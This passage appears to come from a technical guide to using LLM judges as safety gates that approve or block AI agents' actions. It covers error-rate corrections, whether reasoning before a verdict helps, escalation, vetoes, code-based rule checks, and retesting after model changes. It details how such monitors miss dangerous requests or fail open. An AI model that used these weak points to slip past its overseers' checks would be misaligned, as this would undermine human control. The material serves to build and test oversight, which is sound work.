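> share dangerous = (share flagged − false block rate) ÷ (1 − false approval rate − false block rate)

If a classifier misses 15% of harmful requests, wrongly blocks 10% of harmless ones, and flags 12% of all requests, the corrected estimate of the harmful share is 0.02 ÷ 0.75, or 2.7%. This estimate is sensitive to the false block rate. It would be 8.75% if that rate were 5%, and zero if it were 12%. Eight false blocks in 80 harmless cases are compatible with either rate.

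*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. In one example, narrowing the interval to less than 10 points takes about 200 labelled cases. That precision may be enough for grading answers, but not for telling 0.1% from 1%.

The correction remains valid when the share of dangerous requests changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this assumption when it measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how the assumption can fail. On biology questions, one judge was nearly useless at marking one model's answers and moderately good at marking another's. Using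 one set of error rates for both models reversed the result of a comparison, and the confidence interval made the wrong answer look secure. For the same reason, a team should not correct a JSON judge's flag rate with error rates it measured when the judge answered in free text.

No correction works for a gate that never flags anything. Its false approval rate is 100% and its false block rate is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

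### When reasoning first is worth its cost

Most of the evidence for putting reasoning before the verdict comes from tasks that take working out, such as solving mathematics problems or applying Lin's unfamiliar definitions.

Ordinary content moderation may not need written reasoning. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two versions of the same small Llama model on 127,465 examples, one to write its reasoning before the verdict and the other to give only the verdict. The average F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning again, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, so the verdict was usually fixed before the reasoning was written. Na suggests that current moderation benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, and expects it to help when applying a policy takes several steps or requires looking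 something up.

Reasoning takes extra time and computation. In Na's tests, a smaller model that gave only a verdict matched the reasoning guards with about a hundredth of the computation. *Reasoning's Razor* found that reasoning can also make a judge miss more of the dangerous cases when false blocks are strictly limited.

There is therefore a good case for having a judge reason first when it has to trace a script's variables. A judge that screens short messages against a strict limit on false blocks may do better without reasoning first, and comparing D with E on the team's own cases would show whether it does.

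### An option to escalate

Judges often fail to use an "unsure" label when they should. Xu gave four judges 150 claims with conflicting evidence. The prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and included three examples, yet the judges called between 21% and 48% of the claims supported or refuted.

Xu got better results by asking the judges, in a new conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. The two judges that passed Xu's checks on this question recognized the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims they had got wrong, and reported a conflict in fewer than 12% of the claims they had correctly called supported or refuted. An approval system could likewise ask in a second call whether anything about the request points the other way, and escalate if the answer is yes. This would require an extra call each time and cause some needless interruptions.

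Judges can also overuse the option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" as a choice on true-or-false questions. Every model tested then declined to answer far more often, mostly on questions it got right without that choice. The test of version F should therefore count both the dangerous requests that `ask_user` catches and the harmless ones it interrupts.

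### Vetoes and checks by ordinary code

Even when experts write the rubric, a fatal flaw may barely lower a weighted score. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 60 such rubrics in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. On average, a response could fail the lowest-weighted essential criterion and keep 95% of its score. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could rank, less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. A panel of model-generated "experts" decided what was essential, so these figures depend on that panel's judgement.

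Benchmarks use several kinds of veto. *KWBench* (2026) gives a score of zero for failing any mandatory criterion, each of which corresponds to a specific real-world harm. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has strict pass-or-fail conditions and "blockers", which cap the score, for example at 0.60. In an approval system, that cap would stop an action only if the cut-off were above 0.60.

Each veto adds false blocks, and it does nothing if the judge overlooks the problem. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) makes the second point about critical risks in patients' records before an anaesthetic. These limits are a reason to reserve vetoes for the few irreversible harms, and to have ordinary code check for those harms where possible.

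*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) measured how much fixed rules in code add to LLM judges. Researchers planted faults in the records of medical agents' work. The rules caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. If the rules and the judges missed faults independently, they would together catch 96%, so they seem to miss mostly different faults. Language models on a panel, by contrast, tend to make the same mistakes.

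Rules take work to write and maintain, and cover only the dangers that someone foresaw. They may also interrupt often. A quarter of the study's 1,260 agent runs triggered at least one rule, although some of those runs contained real errors. In the backup case, code can check whether a second copy exists and when someone last tested it, but the judge or the user still has to decide whether "free up some space" gives permission to delete the first copy.

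### Failing closed and testing again

The ordering agent's gate failed open, passing every conversation unless something specific went wrong. A gate that fails closed blocks harmless requests that get no usable verdict. If these make up 2% of harmless requests, the false block rate rises by up to 2 points, and it can rise much further if a new model starts returning refusals instead of verdicts. If software automatically repaired a `decision` field, the field would contain the software's guess. Li advises against automatic repair of safety-critical fields and recommends asking for clarification when a check fails.

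A format needs a new test after any change to the model, prompt or schema, including a change to a field's description. It also needs retesting over time, because the provider may change its service. Fan suspected this had happened when one schema's scores fell sharply on a rerun. Zhang and colleagues found that several defects their team had already fixed came back in a later set of conversations, and the gate missed them again.

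Retesting takes little work once the team has labelled cases, because the labels stay valid and only the model's verdicts need to be collected again. Suppose two runs of the same version normally differ on 18 of 600 stored cases. If a run after a provider's update differs from the previous run on 45, that is far more than chance would explain, and someone should read those 45 cases before the judge approves anything else. The team also needs a supply of new cases, because a prompt adjusted many times to suit the same 600 will score better on them than on live requests.
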